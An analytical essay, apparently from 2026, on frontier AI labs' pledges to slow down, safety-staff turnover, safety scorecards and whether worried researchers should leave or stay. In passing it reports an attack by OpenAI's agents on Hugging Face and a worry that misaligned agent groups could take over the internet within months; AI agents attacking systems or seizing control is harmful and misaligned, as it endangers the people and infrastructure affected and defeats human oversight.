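On Friday 11 September 2026, *OpenAI seizes on rogue AI fears, pinkie promises it's being responsible* (Siddiqui, 2026) cited a Bloomberg report that Sam Altman had talked to staff about coordinating a voluntary pause with rival labs. The next day, the leaders of four competing labs backed a slower pace within nine hours of one another, according to *AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes* (Berkowitz, 2026). Dario Amodei published an essay at 10 a.m., Elon Musk wrote "Dario is right" an hour later, and Altman and Demis Hassabis agreed by the evening. Altman also said OpenAI would not go public that year because it had too much safety work to do.

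Amodei (2026) argued in *We Must Pace the Frontier* for pacing AI progress because AI had begun to speed up its own development and the attack by OpenAI's agents on Hugging Face had shown what a misaligned group of agents might do. He worried that such a group could take over the whole internet within 6 to 12 months. He proposed that labs give outside evaluators the same access as employees, that companies in democratic countries agree on safety standards and limits on the rate of progress, and that governments seek a wider agreement with authoritarian countries.

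Outside evaluators were the only measure Anthropic committed to on its own. They may be inconvenient, but a lab can use them without giving up its lead. Limits on speed would mean giving up that lead, and Amodei wanted them to apply to everyone, so that companies could gain time "without sacrificing commercial advantage". In Gan's model, if one lab slows to the pace that would be best for all, its rivals slow only part of the way, and the industry gets much less than the full benefit. Small acts of restraint can even make rivals speed up if the prize for winning is not very large compared with what every surviving lab keeps.

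Antitrust law is another obstacle, because competitors who agree to delay their products may look like a cartel. Amodei wrote that some useful kinds of coordination were "legally challenging" and would need government support. Altman, however, said OpenAI didn't need to wait for legislation or an antitrust exemption before addressing safety, according to ABC News' *AI rivals found rare agreement on safety* (2026).

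China is another source of competitive pressure. In January, in a passage quoted in *Dario Amodei The Adolescence of Technology*, a discussion on LessWrong, Amodei wrote that if every company in the democracies slowed down, authoritarian countries "would simply keep going". By September he thought that the democracies could slow down, but by no more than their lead. How far they could slow down therefore depends on the size of that lead, and some of those best placed to estimate it are companies that benefit from a small estimate.

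Critics doubted the executives' motives. David Sacks, a former Trump official, dared OpenAI and Anthropic to slow down without waiting for the government. He wrote that if they didn't, it would show they were trying to get rules that suited them. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, agreed with Amodei that commercial incentives could cause a race to the bottom, but pointed out that Anthropic was winning the race it wanted to slow. A speed limit might preserve its lead. That can't explain why Musk agreed, since his lab was not in front, but a lab that is behind may hope to catch up while the leaders wait. According to PBS's *Anthropic researcher's resignation sends warning about the dangers of AI development*, Jacob Coxon, who had worked at both OpenAI and Anthropic, said the two companies cared more about beating each other and foreign competitors than about safety.

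On 29 September, Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and the chip company Nvidia signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. They agreed to safety controls and audits, but the accord has no penalties and sets no limit on how fast they may develop AI. Gan concludes that the accord won't slow the race, because each lab still gains as much from going faster.

Anthropic partly took up Sacks's challenge on 30 November, when it postponed the main training of its next model by at least six weeks, until January or later, to improve security and alignment. *Anthropic CEO delays model training, urges AI guardrails* (Lotz, 2026) reported that Amodei called the decision proactive and said no incident had prompted it. The company was also moving more than 100 employees from the teams that build its models to safety and security work, in addition to dozens it had already moved.

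The same announcement gives a rough idea of how much competition shortens the time a lab is willing to wait. *Anthropic hits pause on the release of its next AI model* (Nolan, 2026) reports that Amodei wants the law to require a wait of perhaps 60 to 90 days before a lab uses a much more powerful model to help build the next one. For now, Anthropic will try 14 days, between a sixth and a quarter of the wait it thinks every lab should adopt. Some of the gap may be ordinary caution about a new procedure, but a lab that waits alone also has more to lose from each extra day.

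In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) concedes that the lead that strengthens his "race to the top" also speeds up the field.

Investors did not punish the delay. Anthropic's shares, which had begun trading that month, rose about 7% when the market opened, though that may have been because rumours of an Anthropic breakthrough in code-breaking had spread over the weekend. A six-week delay is also short enough for shareholders to forgive, especially at a company that is ahead. Anthropic has said it could extend the delay if it isn't satisfied with its progress by January. Extending it while a rival was launching a better model would be much stronger evidence that a lab can slow down alone.

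## Does the pattern hold across other labs and against ordinary turnover?

The full pattern, in which founders worried about AI take money and then lose their safety staff, is hard to find outside DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic. Microsoft and Meta broke up their responsible AI teams, but neither company was founded out of worry about AI. Four younger labs raised large sums and lost founders or staff, mostly for reasons that had little to do with safety. The best evidence of unusually high turnover among safety staff is from OpenAI in 2024, when one group shrank several times faster than it would have through ordinary turnover.

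### Microsoft and Meta

Microsoft's ethics and society team helped product designers apply the company's responsible AI principles. Platformer reported in March 2023 that the team had about 30 people in 2020. In October 2022 Microsoft moved most of them to other teams and kept about seven. It laid off those seven the following March, while cutting 10,000 jobs companywide. Platformer had a recording of the October meeting, in which a vice-president told the team that Microsoft's top executives were pressing hard to get OpenAI's newest models to customers quickly.

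That is unusually direct evidence of commercial pressure, because a manager gave the reason to the people affected and wasn't speaking for publication. But Microsoft kept a separate Office of Responsible AI, which writes its rules. Two months after the layoffs, the company said that nearly 350 people worked on responsible AI, just over a third of them full time. Microsoft now also has a superintelligence group, which is recruiting from DeepMind's traditional hiring ground in Europe, according to *Google DeepMind is losing its grip on elite AI talent* (Nolan, 2026).

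Meta split up its Responsible AI team in November 2023, The Information reported. Most members moved to the group building generative AI products. Meta said it would keep investing in safe and responsible AI and that the staff would continue to support that work. The team appears to have been absorbed into product development, though it may not have had much authority to lose. Business Insider had reported that the team had little autonomy and had to negotiate at length before it could put its ideas into practice.

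Both teams dealt mostly with harms from existing products, such as bias, and companies now publish little about these harms. *Real-World Gaps in AI Governance Research* (Strauss, Moure and colleagues, 2025) examined 1,178 safety and reliability papers that five AI companies and six American universities published between January 2020 and March 2025. The companies focused increasingly on alignment and on testing models before release, and less on bias. Only 4% of the corporate papers dealt with high-stakes areas such as persuasion, misinformation, medicine and finance, compared with 6% of the academic ones.

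Alignment papers did not become rarer, as they should have if commercial pressure mainly hurt long-range research. One explanation is that companies avoid publishing research that would reflect badly on products they already sell. Another is that much alignment research helps the product, since Strauss and colleagues count fine-tuning and training on human feedback as alignment. They also used an OpenAI model to sort the papers, and they could not count companies' unpublished research.

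Microsoft and Meta had plenty of money and were not founded on a promise to put safety first, yet Microsoft broke up a responsible AI team in the months around ChatGPT's launch in November 2022, and Meta did the same about a year later. Competition to release products can therefore put pressure on such teams whatever the company's origins.

### Four younger labs

**Inflection** comes closest to the full pattern. Mustafa Suleyman, the DeepMind co-founder who had pressed Google for an ethics board, started it in 2022 with Karén Simonyan and Reid Hoffman. The company, a public benefit corporation, raised $1.3 billion in 2023 from investors including Microsoft. In March 2024 Microsoft hired Suleyman, Simonyan and most of the roughly 70 staff, and reportedly paid Inflection about $650 million, mostly to license its models. Microsoft had also offered to hire OpenAI's staff four months earlier.

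Inflection's directors still had a legal duty to consider the public benefit, but most of the people who had built its models had left. The company turned to selling AI to businesses. In May 2024 it promised, with other developers, to publish a safety framework, but *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) found that it had not yet done so. There is no sign that its staff left over safety. Their chatbot, Pi, had earned little, and Microsoft could give them far more computing power.

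**xAI** fits less well. Elon Musk founded it in 2023, the year he signed an open letter calling for a six-month pause in training the most powerful models. His rocket company, SpaceX, bought it in February 2026 at a valuation of $250 billion. By the end of March, all 11 co-founders he had recruited had reportedly left (The Next Web, 2026). One of them, Jimmy Ba, had led research and safety. He thanked Musk and said he would stay close to the team (Fortune, 2026).

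The Decoder reports that two former employees of xAI, now SpaceX's AI division, complained about safety. One said there was "zero safety whatsoever in the company" and that Musk deliberately pushed for a less restricted model because he regarded safety measures as censorship. If that is right, Musk's own convictions harmed safety at xAI more than pressure from investors did. The Decoder also reports more ordinary reasons for leaving. Staff felt stuck catching up with OpenAI and Anthropic, and several used money from the SpaceX merger to start companies.

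**Safe Superintelligence (SSI)** is the most deliberate attempt to avoid commercial pressure. Ilya Sutskever founded it with Daniel Gross and Daniel Levy in 2024, after leaving OpenAI. SSI said on its website that it would advance capabilities "as fast as possible while making sure our safety always remains ahead" (quoted in Fortune, 2025). It planned to release nothing until it had built a safe superintelligence, so no customers would be waiting for a launch.

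SSI still needs investors. It had raised $3 billion by November 2025 and $7 billion by August 2026, when Globes' *SSI could be set to unveil revolutionary language model* (2026) reported that its first product might be close. In July the chipmaker Nvidia took a substantial stake, which SSI said would let it increase its computing power tenfold within 12 months (Dina, *Nvidia invests in Sutskever's SSI to 10x its compute*, 2026).

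If SSI released a product early, investor pressure would not necessarily be the reason. Sutskever had already conceded, in an interview that The Decoder summarised, that a gradual release might be needed to show society how powerful AI was. OpenAI gives a similar reason for releasing models step by step, so outsiders would find it hard to tell whether SSI had changed its mind or needed revenue. SSI's one prominent loss is Gross, who appears to have left for a better offer. He went to Meta in July 2025 after Meta had tried and failed to buy SSI, according to the technology site i-SCOOP.

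**Thinking Machines** was never mainly a safety project. Mira Murati, OpenAI's former chief technology officer, announced it in February 2025, and its stated mission is "to build AI that extends human will and judgment". It raised about $2 billion that July. In January 2026 several of its researchers, including the co-founders Barret Zoph and Luke Metz, returned to OpenAI. Thinking Machines had reportedly dismissed Zoph for unethical conduct, but OpenAI said it did not share those concerns, according to Fortune (2026). These researchers left the newer lab for the more commercial one, the reverse of what the pattern predicts.

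Thinking Machines Lab released its first model in July 2026 and let anyone download and modify it (*Thinking Machines Lab's Inkling*, 2026). It has since been in talks to raise at least $1 billion more at a valuation of at least $40 billion, according to The Information (*Thinking Machines Lab In Talks to Raise Billions*). Murati argued in June that AI has too few structural checks (Dina, 2026, *Mira Murati resurfaces with AI governance warning, new product*).

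### How many people would have left anyway?

The most widely quoted figures on turnover come from SignalFire (2025), a venture capital firm. It looked at people who had joined each company at least two years earlier and counted how many were still there at the end of their second year.

| Company | Still there after two years | Implied loss per year |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 80% | 11% |
| DeepMind | 78% | 12% |
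| OpenAI | 67% | 18% |
| Meta (whole company) | 64% | 20% |

The yearly losses are calculated as if people left at a steady rate. At OpenAI, for example, if 18% leave each year, about 67% remain after two years (0.82 × 0.82).

Press accounts define the figure differently. Nolan (2025), in *OpenAI and DeepMind are losing engineers to Anthropic*, says it covers employees hired over the last two years, which would include people who had barely any time to leave. TechRepublic's *Highest Staff Retention Rate of AI Giants is This Startup* says it covers people hired between 2021 and early 2023, which fits SignalFire's own definition better.

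SignalFire took the data from LinkedIn profiles, which people write themselves and don't always update. The firm invests in AI companies and promotes its database to founders as a reason to work with it, so it benefits from publishing striking numbers. But that incentive gives it no obvious reason to rank OpenAI below DeepMind.

These rates can be compared with an estimate by Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher. *Exodus at OpenAI* (Goldman, 2024) reports his August 2024 estimate that about 30 people at the company had been working on AGI safety and only about 16 remained. He described the departures as slow and steady during 2024, which means that about 14 people left in roughly eight months.

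At OpenAI's reported two-year retention rate of 67%, a team of 30 should lose about 10 people in two years. Over eight months, a third of that time, about 87.5% should stay (the cube root of 0.67), so the team should lose about four people. Kokotajlo's figure is more than three times as high.

If everyone had decided independently, the chance of losing 14 or more people in eight months would have been about 1 in 200,000. But if the same 14 had left over two full years, the chance would have been about 1 in 12, which isn't remarkable. Kokotajlo was also estimating from memory, as a critic of the company, and he chose whom to count. Goldman's article names ten people who left, and Kokotajlo, who also left, brings the total to eleven. Even eleven departures in eight months would be almost three times the expected number.

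Safety staff probably left OpenAI faster than usual that year, but the comparison with SignalFire's rate can't show that they left because they worked on safety, since that rate covers new employees in all kinds of jobs. Experienced researchers get more outside offers. Many researchers at OpenAI had also recently been able to sell shares at nearly three times the previous year's valuation, and wealthy people can more easily afford to quit.

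They also did not decide independently. Sutskever and Jan Leike resigned together in May, OpenAI disbanded their team, and people who had joined to work with them had less reason to stay. Some of the anger may have been left over from the failed attempt to dismiss Sam Altman. Kokotajlo thought his colleagues were "individually giving up" on OpenAI's readiness for AGI, but said he couldn't speak for all of them. John Schulman, whom Goldman lists among those who left, said publicly that a lack of support for alignment research was not his reason for leaving.

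A much better test would be to follow 30 of OpenAI's capability researchers, with similar seniority and shareholdings, over the same eight months. If 12 of them had also left, safety concerns would explain very little of the turnover. Nobody has published such a count. A rough substitute is DeepMind's paper on AlphaFold2, its system for predicting the shapes of proteins. Nolan reports that 13 of the paper's 29 named authors have since left DeepMind. That is almost the same share as in Kokotajlo's estimate, but over about five years.

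### When capability researchers leave

Nolan's figures for 2026 come from Zeki Data, which tracked 20,900 people in research and advanced engineering at ten companies. In the third quarter of 2026, DeepMind hired about two such people for each one who left, down from about twelve in the second quarter of 2023. In 2025, the ratio of hires to departures was 3 at Meta, 5.7 at OpenAI and 22 at Anthropic.

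A lab's hiring ratio depends on how fast it grows as well as how often people leave. If two labs of the same size each lose 100 people, but one hires 200 and the other hires 2,200, their ratios are 2 and 22 even though staff are equally likely to leave. Zeki also reports that research and engineering staff have grown by about 97% a year at OpenAI and 152% at Anthropic since 2022. Combining those growth rates with the 2025 ratios gives a yearly loss of about 14% of the average workforce at OpenAI and 4% at Anthropic. These estimates are rough because the growth rates and ratios cover different periods. But the labs rank in the same order as in SignalFire's figures, and both losses are far below half a team in eight months.

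Zeki relied on public information and may have missed people. It also left out managers and executives, so its figures can't show whether safety leaders leave more often than other leaders. It did not report separate rates for safety staff, so it doesn't provide the comparison critics need to support their argument.

Well-known departures in 2026 show that top researchers have many other reasons to move. In June Noam Shazeer, who co-led Google's Gemini models, left for OpenAI. Google had earlier paid more than $2 billion to hire him and part of his team from the start-up Character.ai, according to Axios' *AI lab musical chairs hits Google the hardest*. John Jumper, who shared a Nobel Prize for AlphaFold, went to Anthropic the same week, and two of his AlphaFold colleagues soon followed. In August Jeff Dean left Google with three senior colleagues to found Discovery Loop, a public benefit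 corporation. Axios reported that Google will invest in the company and supply its cloud computing.

None of them is known to have left over safety. Five current and former DeepMind staff told Nolan that people were leaving because of cash offers, low morale, frustration at Google's position in the race, and the chance to own shares in OpenAI or Anthropic before those companies went public. Some also disliked the move from open-ended science to work on Gemini. "Suddenly they were asked to build products for Google," a former engineer said of colleagues who had joined before 2023.

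That complaint is about commercial pressure on research in general. DeepMind had also tightened its publishing rules and introduced a six-month embargo on some sensitive papers. If product work is displacing protein science as well as safety research, safety teams may be suffering from the same change as other research teams.

The capability researchers are an imperfect comparison group because some of them also care about safety. Axios lists responsible leadership among the things top researchers consider, along with pay, computing power and a lab's chances of leading the field. A quarter of the people who left DeepMind in the year to August 2026 went to Anthropic. They might have wanted a more careful employer, valuable shares, or both.

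### What independent scorecards measure

Two recent comparisons score the companies' safety practices directly. The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026), published in July, assesses nine companies on 37 indicators in six areas, from testing for dangerous abilities to protecting whistleblowers. Seven outside experts graded the areas they knew best, using evidence collected up to 3 June. The index averages their grades into a score on the US grade-point scale, where 4.0 is an A.

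Stelling and colleagues, of the research organisation SaferAI, examined only the companies' published safety frameworks. They scored 12 frameworks against 65 weighted criteria based on risk management in industries such as aviation and nuclear power. Firm promises scored higher than phrases like "may consider".

| Company | AI Safety Index, 2026 | Framework score, 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | C+ (2.66) | 34% |
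| OpenAI | C (2.28) | 33% |
| Google DeepMind | C (2.01) | 20% |
| Meta | D+ (1.32) | 21% |
| Microsoft | Not covered | 18% |
| xAI | F (0.65) | 16% |
| DeepSeek | F (0.47) | No framework |
| Mistral | F (0.33) | No framework |

The index lists OpenAI's grade as C in its table and C+ in its text. The lowest score SaferAI gave was 8%, and the median was 18%. A company that adopted the best existing practice on every criterion would have scored 54%.

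The three labs whose founders talked most about danger lead the index even after taking billions of dollars, so commercial pressure has not made them as careless as the other labs. DeepSeek, a Chinese lab built inside its founder's hedge fund with no outside investors, got an F. A lab can evidently have weak safety practices without investors demanding them.

But a lab can lead the ranking and still be less careful than it once was. Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026) highlights the index's finding that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had all weakened or dropped earlier commitments to pause. Meta's inclusion suggests that an industry-wide cause, such as competition, matters more than anything peculiar to labs with idealistic founders.

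Both scorecards depend mainly on what companies choose to disclose. The Future of Life Institute can't verify the companies' claims, and it campaigns for limits on advanced AI. One of the institute's indicators rewards companies for answering its survey. The institute also added two indicators and a new reviewer for this edition, so OpenAI's fall from C+ to C since the previous winter may mean little.

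Stelling and colleagues measured whether a framework contained a promise, not whether the company kept it. xAI, for example, promised a report on test results but released Grok 4 without one. The study scored Anthropic's May 2025 policy, which still contained the promise to pause. SaferAI had helped write the framework for G42, an Emirati company that came third.

The median score for having a senior executive dedicated to risk was zero, and seven of the 12 companies scored zero for internal audit. Other dangerous industries use both partly to stop business interests from overriding safety.

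### The labs side by side

In the last column, "capital" stands for the claim that safety-minded founders took money they needed, "influence" for the claim that funders or the market gained influence over decisions, and "staff" for the claim that safety-minded people left or lost authority.

| Lab | Deal | Later departure or absorption | Stated reason | Best rival explanation | Claims supported |
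|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepMind | Sale to Google, 2014 | Merged with Google Brain, 2023; Hassabis gives up daily control, 2026 | Faster progress; time for AGI and science | Hassabis had tired of running a product business | Capital, influence; staff in part |
| OpenAI | Microsoft's investments from 2019 | Anthropic's founders leave, 2020; three safety teams disbanded, 2024–26 | Leike: products came before safety. OpenAI: integration works better | Distrust of Altman | All three |
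| Anthropic | Amazon, Google and other investors; share sale, 2026 | Sharma and Coxon resign, 2026 | Pressure to set values aside; the race | Fear of careless rivals | Capital; influence in part; staff weakly |
| Microsoft | None needed | Ethics and society team cut, 2022–23 | Getting OpenAI's models to customers quickly | Company-wide layoffs and a second responsible-AI office | Influence; staff in part |
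| Meta | None needed | Responsible AI team split up, 2023 | Continued support for responsible AI from other teams | General cost-cutting | Staff, through absorption |
| Inflection | $1.3 billion from Microsoft and others, 2023 | Microsoft hires most staff, 2024 | A new consumer AI group at Microsoft | More computing power | Capital, influence |
| xAI | Sale to SpaceX, 2026 | All 11 recruited co-founders leave by March 2026 | Mostly friendly farewells | Musk's management; money to start companies | Capital in part |
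| SSI | $7 billion by August 2026 | Gross leaves for Meta, 2025 | No public complaint about safety | A better offer | Capital |
| Thinking Machines | About $2 billion, 2025 | Co-founders return to OpenAI, 2026 | Disputed in Zoph's case | OpenAI's greater resources | None clearly |

OpenAI is the only lab where the evidence supports all three claims well. Unsurprisingly, the claim about capital holds at most of the labs whose founders stressed safety. The claim about staff applies much less widely than one might expect from the number of famous resignations.

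### The cases nobody sees

Nine labs are too few for a statistical test, and the cases are not independent. Former leaders of DeepMind or OpenAI founded five of the labs, so one quarrel at OpenAI can be counted twice, as a departure from one lab and as the origin of another. Journalists and researchers also pay the most attention to labs where something went wrong.

Public resignations distort the count further. Suppose 100 safety researchers and 100 capability researchers leave in a year. If one in five of the safety researchers explains why in public, but only one in fifty of the others does, newspapers will report 20 departures over safety and two over anything else. A safety researcher who stays and quietly persuades her manager to delay a launch won't appear in the count.

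Contracts hide some departures and criticism. Until May 2024, people leaving OpenAI could lose their shares under its exit agreements if they criticised the company, and the 2026 index marked Meta down for actively enforcing a non-disparagement agreement. DeepMind has reportedly paid some researchers to do nothing for six to 12 months so that they could not join a rival. According to Nolan, OpenAI has reportedly offered bonuses of more than $2 million, plus shares worth $20 million or more, to researchers whom SSI wanted to hire. Someone who takes such a bonus counts as satisfied in the retention figures, whatever they think of the company's safety work.

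## Is it better for safety-minded researchers to leave, stay or start a new lab?

The answer depends mostly on what the researcher does. Someone who makes models more capable and thinks the race is dangerous has little reason to stay, because her work speeds up that race. The case for staying is much stronger for someone who can delay a launch or whose safety research needs the lab's own models. Starting another frontier lab is the hardest choice to defend, since it adds a competitor.

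The economist Albert Hirschman described this kind of choice in *Exit, Voice, and Loyalty* (1970). People who are unhappy with an organisation can leave it (exit) or try to change it from inside (voice). Loyalty makes them put off leaving and complain first. The possibility of exit can strengthen voice, because managers listen to people they are afraid of losing. But if leaving is too easy, the people who care most go first, and they are often the ones who would have objected most effectively. Hirschman's example was the Nigerian railway, whose service stayed poor even though trucks competed with it. The most demanding customers switched to trucks, and because the railway could rely on public money, losing them put little pressure on its managers to improve.

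Similarly, a worried safety researcher at a frontier lab can usually find another good job, and the lab can go on selling its models without her.

Hirschman also considered organisations whose harm people can't escape by leaving. A researcher who resigns is in as much danger as before from whatever the lab builds, which gives her a reason to stay and keep objecting. But he noticed that this reasoning can trap people, because the worse the organisation gets, the more they feel they must stay to prevent something worse still.

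### Bengio's call to leave

Yoshua Bengio is a computer scientist whose work on deep learning helped make today's models possible. On 8 October 2026 he published an open letter to researchers at the labs, *If you prioritize safety, leave frontier AI companies* (Bengio, 2026). His argument has three main premises:

1. The labs' safety work isn't slowing the race enough, partly because it can conflict with the aim of making the next model easier to ship.
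2. Neither the labs' executives nor governments are on course to slow it in time.
3. Safer projects exist, and they need the people the labs now employ.

He granted that insiders have far more information and resources than the public. He also admitted that for years he had believed what he needed to believe to keep doing work he loved.

The safer project Bengio had in mind was his own, so he was recruiting as well as warning. LawZero, a Montreal nonprofit he founded in 2025, is trying to build AI that is safe by design, and Canada and Germany had just committed more than $200 million to it. That is a lot for a nonprofit, but Anthropic spent about as much on computing and infrastructure every two days in the third quarter of 2026. Bengio says he has a plan to secure billions more. Until he gets that money, people who join LawZero will have to give up working at the largest scale.

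Others add that resignations deprive a lab of scarce labour, though this is less true of most technology workers than it used to be. JS Tan, a labour organiser interviewed in *How Can Tech Workers Defeat the Oligarchy?* (Blanc, 2026), says that employees had a lot of bargaining power until about 2022 because they could easily find other jobs. He says companies have since laid people off, including members of AI ethics teams, partly to regain bargaining power. The best AI researchers are still scarce enough for labs to offer them tens of millions of dollars. But AI now does part of the research, so even their departures may matter less each year.

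The effect of a call like Bengio's also depends on who responds. Suppose a lab has 1,000 researchers, 50 of them working on long-range safety. If 30 people resign out of worry and 25 of those are from the safety group, the lab loses half its safety researchers and about 0.5% of the rest. It can still build its next model almost as fast as before, with fewer people to object.

One objection to leaving is that it can weaken a lab's safety work. Something like this happened at OpenAI, which disbanded its Superalignment team when Ilya Sutskever and Jan Leike resigned. The objection doesn't apply to capability researchers, whose resignations take nothing away from safety work.

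### Does speaking out work?

Researchers who resign can speak more freely, although contracts may limit this. When Daniel Kokotajlo left OpenAI in 2024, he refused to sign its exit agreement. The New York Times reported that he had been prepared to lose shares worth about $1.7 million, most of what he owned. Soon after, Vox reported on the agreements, and OpenAI withdrew the threat to former employees' shares. This is the clearest case of a departure changing a lab's policy, though the policy concerned the right to criticise the company rather than how it built AI.

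Jacob Coxon's resignation from Anthropic in September 2026 got far more public attention. In *One resignation turned the embers of AI fear into a wildfire*, Lambert (2026) points out that researchers had been giving similar warnings for years without much effect. He thinks this one spread because the attack on Hugging Face and AI's new results in mathematics had already made people uneasy. Nolan noted that this time, important staff still at Anthropic also publicly endorsed the warning. Coxon's exit was therefore more persuasive because others had stayed.

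One resignation can also prompt others to speak. Joe Benton had left Anthropic's safety team two weeks earlier to join METR. He had planned to explain his decision eventually, but Coxon's resignation made him want to say more straight away. In *Why I left Anthropic's safety team to hold AI companies accountable* (Benton, 2026), he wrote that many of his former colleagues were terrified by the risks of what they were building.

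Four lab leaders backed a slower pace within days of Coxon's resignation, and the White House accord followed that month. The resignation probably made it harder for them to stay silent. But Dario Amodei gave the Hugging Face attack and AI's growing role in research as his reasons in his essay, so he might have written it anyway.

The attention also produced a backlash. In *Who is behind the AI safety backlash?*, Johnston (2026) describes a campaign that portrayed former employees and others who warn about AI as part of a paid influence operation. He says industry insiders and political groups did much to spread these claims, which won support from several politicians and the White House. Researchers who leave to speak publicly can't control who uses their words or why.

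### The right to warn

In June 2024, thirteen current and former employees of OpenAI and Google DeepMind published an open letter called *A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence*. Eleven of them had worked at OpenAI, and six signed anonymously. They asked AI companies to make four promises:

- Not to use contracts to stop people criticising them over risks.
- To provide an anonymous way to raise concerns with the board, regulators and an independent organisation.
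- To support a culture of open criticism.
- Not to retaliate against people who publish confidential information about risks after other channels have failed.

They explained that ordinary whistleblower laws mostly protect people who report illegal acts, while many of the dangers they worried about were legal. A company could reasonably hesitate to make the last promise, because documents that reveal a danger might also help a rival or an attacker. OpenAI replied that it already had an anonymous hotline.

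California has since partly met these demands with its Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, which took effect on 1 January 2026. The Act forbids frontier developers from silencing or punishing certain employees who report a specific and substantial danger from a catastrophic risk, even if the company has broken no law. A catastrophic risk is roughly one that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people, or do more than $1 billion of damage, in a single incident. The largest developers must also run an anonymous internal reporting channel and give each person who uses it monthly updates on what they have done about the report.

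The Act protects only employees responsible for assessing, managing or addressing the risk of serious safety incidents. It protects them when they report to the state attorney general, federal authorities, or people inside the company with the power to act, but not when they go to a newspaper. A pretraining researcher like Coxon probably wouldn't qualify, though California's general whistleblower law protects any employee who reports a suspected breach of the law to the authorities.

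The European Union's rules cover more people but fewer dangers. Since 2 August 2026, its Whistleblower Directive has protected people who report breaches of the EU's AI Act, including contractors, former staff and job applicants. They can go to the press if they have reported a breach officially and nobody has acted within the legal time limit, or if there is an imminent danger to the public. But they need reasonable grounds to believe that a company has broken the Act, so someone who reports a reckless but lawful decision might not be protected. A researcher in San Francisco could send a tip to the EU's AI Office, but would probably struggle to use European law against an American employer that dismissed her.

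The letter plausibly helped bring about California's protections, which resemble several of its demands. But Scott Wiener, the state senator behind the Act, was already working on AI safety legislation when the letter appeared.

### The case for staying

Several writers responded to calls to leave the labs that autumn, though not all addressed Bengio directly. Halberstadt (2026), in *Stop boycotting alignment roles!*, argues that many talented engineers want to work at Anthropic or Google DeepMind, so if a worried person turns down an alignment job, someone equally skilled who doesn't care about the danger will take it. He also thinks people have much more influence inside a lab than outside; Demis Hassabis similarly came to prefer taking part in decisions.

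These claims partly conflict, because a researcher whom a lab can replace that easily may not have much influence over it. Her influence would have to come from her concern about the danger. For example, she might choose research that could apply to much stronger systems, while her replacement would only patch faults in the current one.

Staff objections have changed decisions, mostly when many people backed them or threatened to leave. Google dropped a Pentagon contract in 2018 after employees protested. OpenAI's executives gave up the idea of getting countries to bid for AGI after several employees talked about quitting. OpenAI's employees also forced the board to take Sam Altman back, so staff don't always use their power on the side of caution. But Alex Turner's campaign against another Google deal with the Pentagon failed despite his colleagues' support.

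New York Magazine interviewed eight people who had left OpenAI, Anthropic or Google DeepMind. According to a Chinese summary, *为什么顶尖的AI研究员，开始纷纷叛逃自己所在的公司？* (不懂经, 2026), staff complained that leaders listened carefully and promised change but then did nothing. People whose objections succeeded are more likely to have stayed, so interviews with former employees will make objecting from inside look less effective than it is.

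A more serious objection is that the lab may change the researcher. *Several promising software engineers have asked me*, an essay on the Effective Altruism Forum, warns that institutional pressure can distort what lab employees do. Its main complaint is that most safety work at the labs "enables or excuses continued scaling" and does not address the hard problems. Researchers may not notice the change in themselves, as Bengio's confession suggests. Even an outsider can become careful about what he says. Joe Carlsmith, a philosopher who studied AI risk at the charitable funder Open Philanthropy, showed *Leaving Open Philanthropy, going to Anthropic* (Carlsmith, 2025) to Anthropic's communications staff before publishing it, two weeks before he started work there. He said he was speaking only for himself, and there is no sign that the staff changed anything.

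Halberstadt recommends that people publicly state their red lines before they join a lab. A researcher might announce that she will resign if the lab releases a model that failed the lab's own safety tests. This makes her threat more believable. It also gives her some protection from the trap Hirschman described, because she will already have decided what would be bad enough to make her leave.

### Did safety-minded founders speed up the race?

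The main argument for starting a lab is Anthropic's "race to the top", the idea that a safety-focused lab can push its competitors to adopt better safety practices. Critics answer that safety-minded founders have mostly created more rivals, with more funding.

They can point to the help that people worried about AI gave to all three of the leading labs:

- Eliezer Yudkowsky, one of the first people to warn that AI could kill everyone, introduced DeepMind's founders to Peter Thiel, their first big investor.
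- Open Philanthropy gave OpenAI $30 million in 2017, and its director, Holden Karnofsky, joined OpenAI's board.
- Jaan Tallinn, a co-founder of Skype who funds AI safety research, led Anthropic's first investment round in 2021, which raised $124 million.

Altman wrote in 2023 that Yudkowsky, one of his critics, had done more than anyone else to accelerate AGI. He was right that people who feared AGI were among the first to take it seriously.

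It is hard to say how much later powerful AI would have arrived without safety-minded people. Google had its own AI research group before it bought DeepMind, and OpenAI built its language models on a method that Google researchers had published. Safety-minded people may have brought the race forward by some years without being necessary for it.

Anthropic is the best test of the case for starting a lab. In *Comments on Anthropic's Strategy* (2026), the critic CA23 accepts that the company has probably improved some of its competitors' safety practices and that its commercial success helps it influence policy. But CA23 thinks Anthropic's strategy is to race to the most capable AI it can control and then use its lead for safety research, and expects that lead to be less than a month. If that is right, Anthropic couldn't wait the 60 to 90 days between models that Amodei wants the law to require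 without being overtaken.

People can also start organisations that don't compete with the labs. METR, which Benton was joining, and AVERI, an auditing institute that former OpenAI employee Miles Brundage founded, both examine AI companies from outside. Neither builds frontier models, but both depend on the labs for access.

Researchers who stay could also press for a pause at their own lab. Irving (2026), in *Against strawmanning unilateral pauses*, proposes that one lab stop capability research, move the staff to alignment and products, and resume if no other lab follows. Anthropic postponed its next model four weeks after the post, but there is no evidence that the post influenced the decision. Anthropic also tied the length of the delay to its own progress, not to what its rivals did.

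### Which disagreements are about facts?

Scott Alexander, a widely read blogger who writes about AI risk, made the fullest case against mass resignations in *Against SURA* ("stop unilaterally, raise awareness"). As Mowshowitz (2026) summarises it in *Scott Alexander's Against SURA Seems Deeply Confused*, Alexander argues that a global pause would be best but probably won't happen. The world may then depend on whichever labs take alignment most seriously, he argues, and persuading careful people and companies to stop would weaken those labs.

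Mowshowitz agrees that much of the hope lies in scenarios without a global pause, but he thinks reasonable versions of quitting and speaking out would probably help in those too. This disagreement is about facts, and evidence could settle much of it by showing how much resignations slow a lab, whether they influence governments, and how large a lead the careful labs will have.

Some people would still disagree even with that evidence. Suppose a researcher knew that her resignation would raise the chance of catastrophe from 10% to 11%, because her replacement would be less careful. She should stay if she judges choices only by their results, but resign if she believes it is wrong to help build something that might kill everyone, whatever others do.

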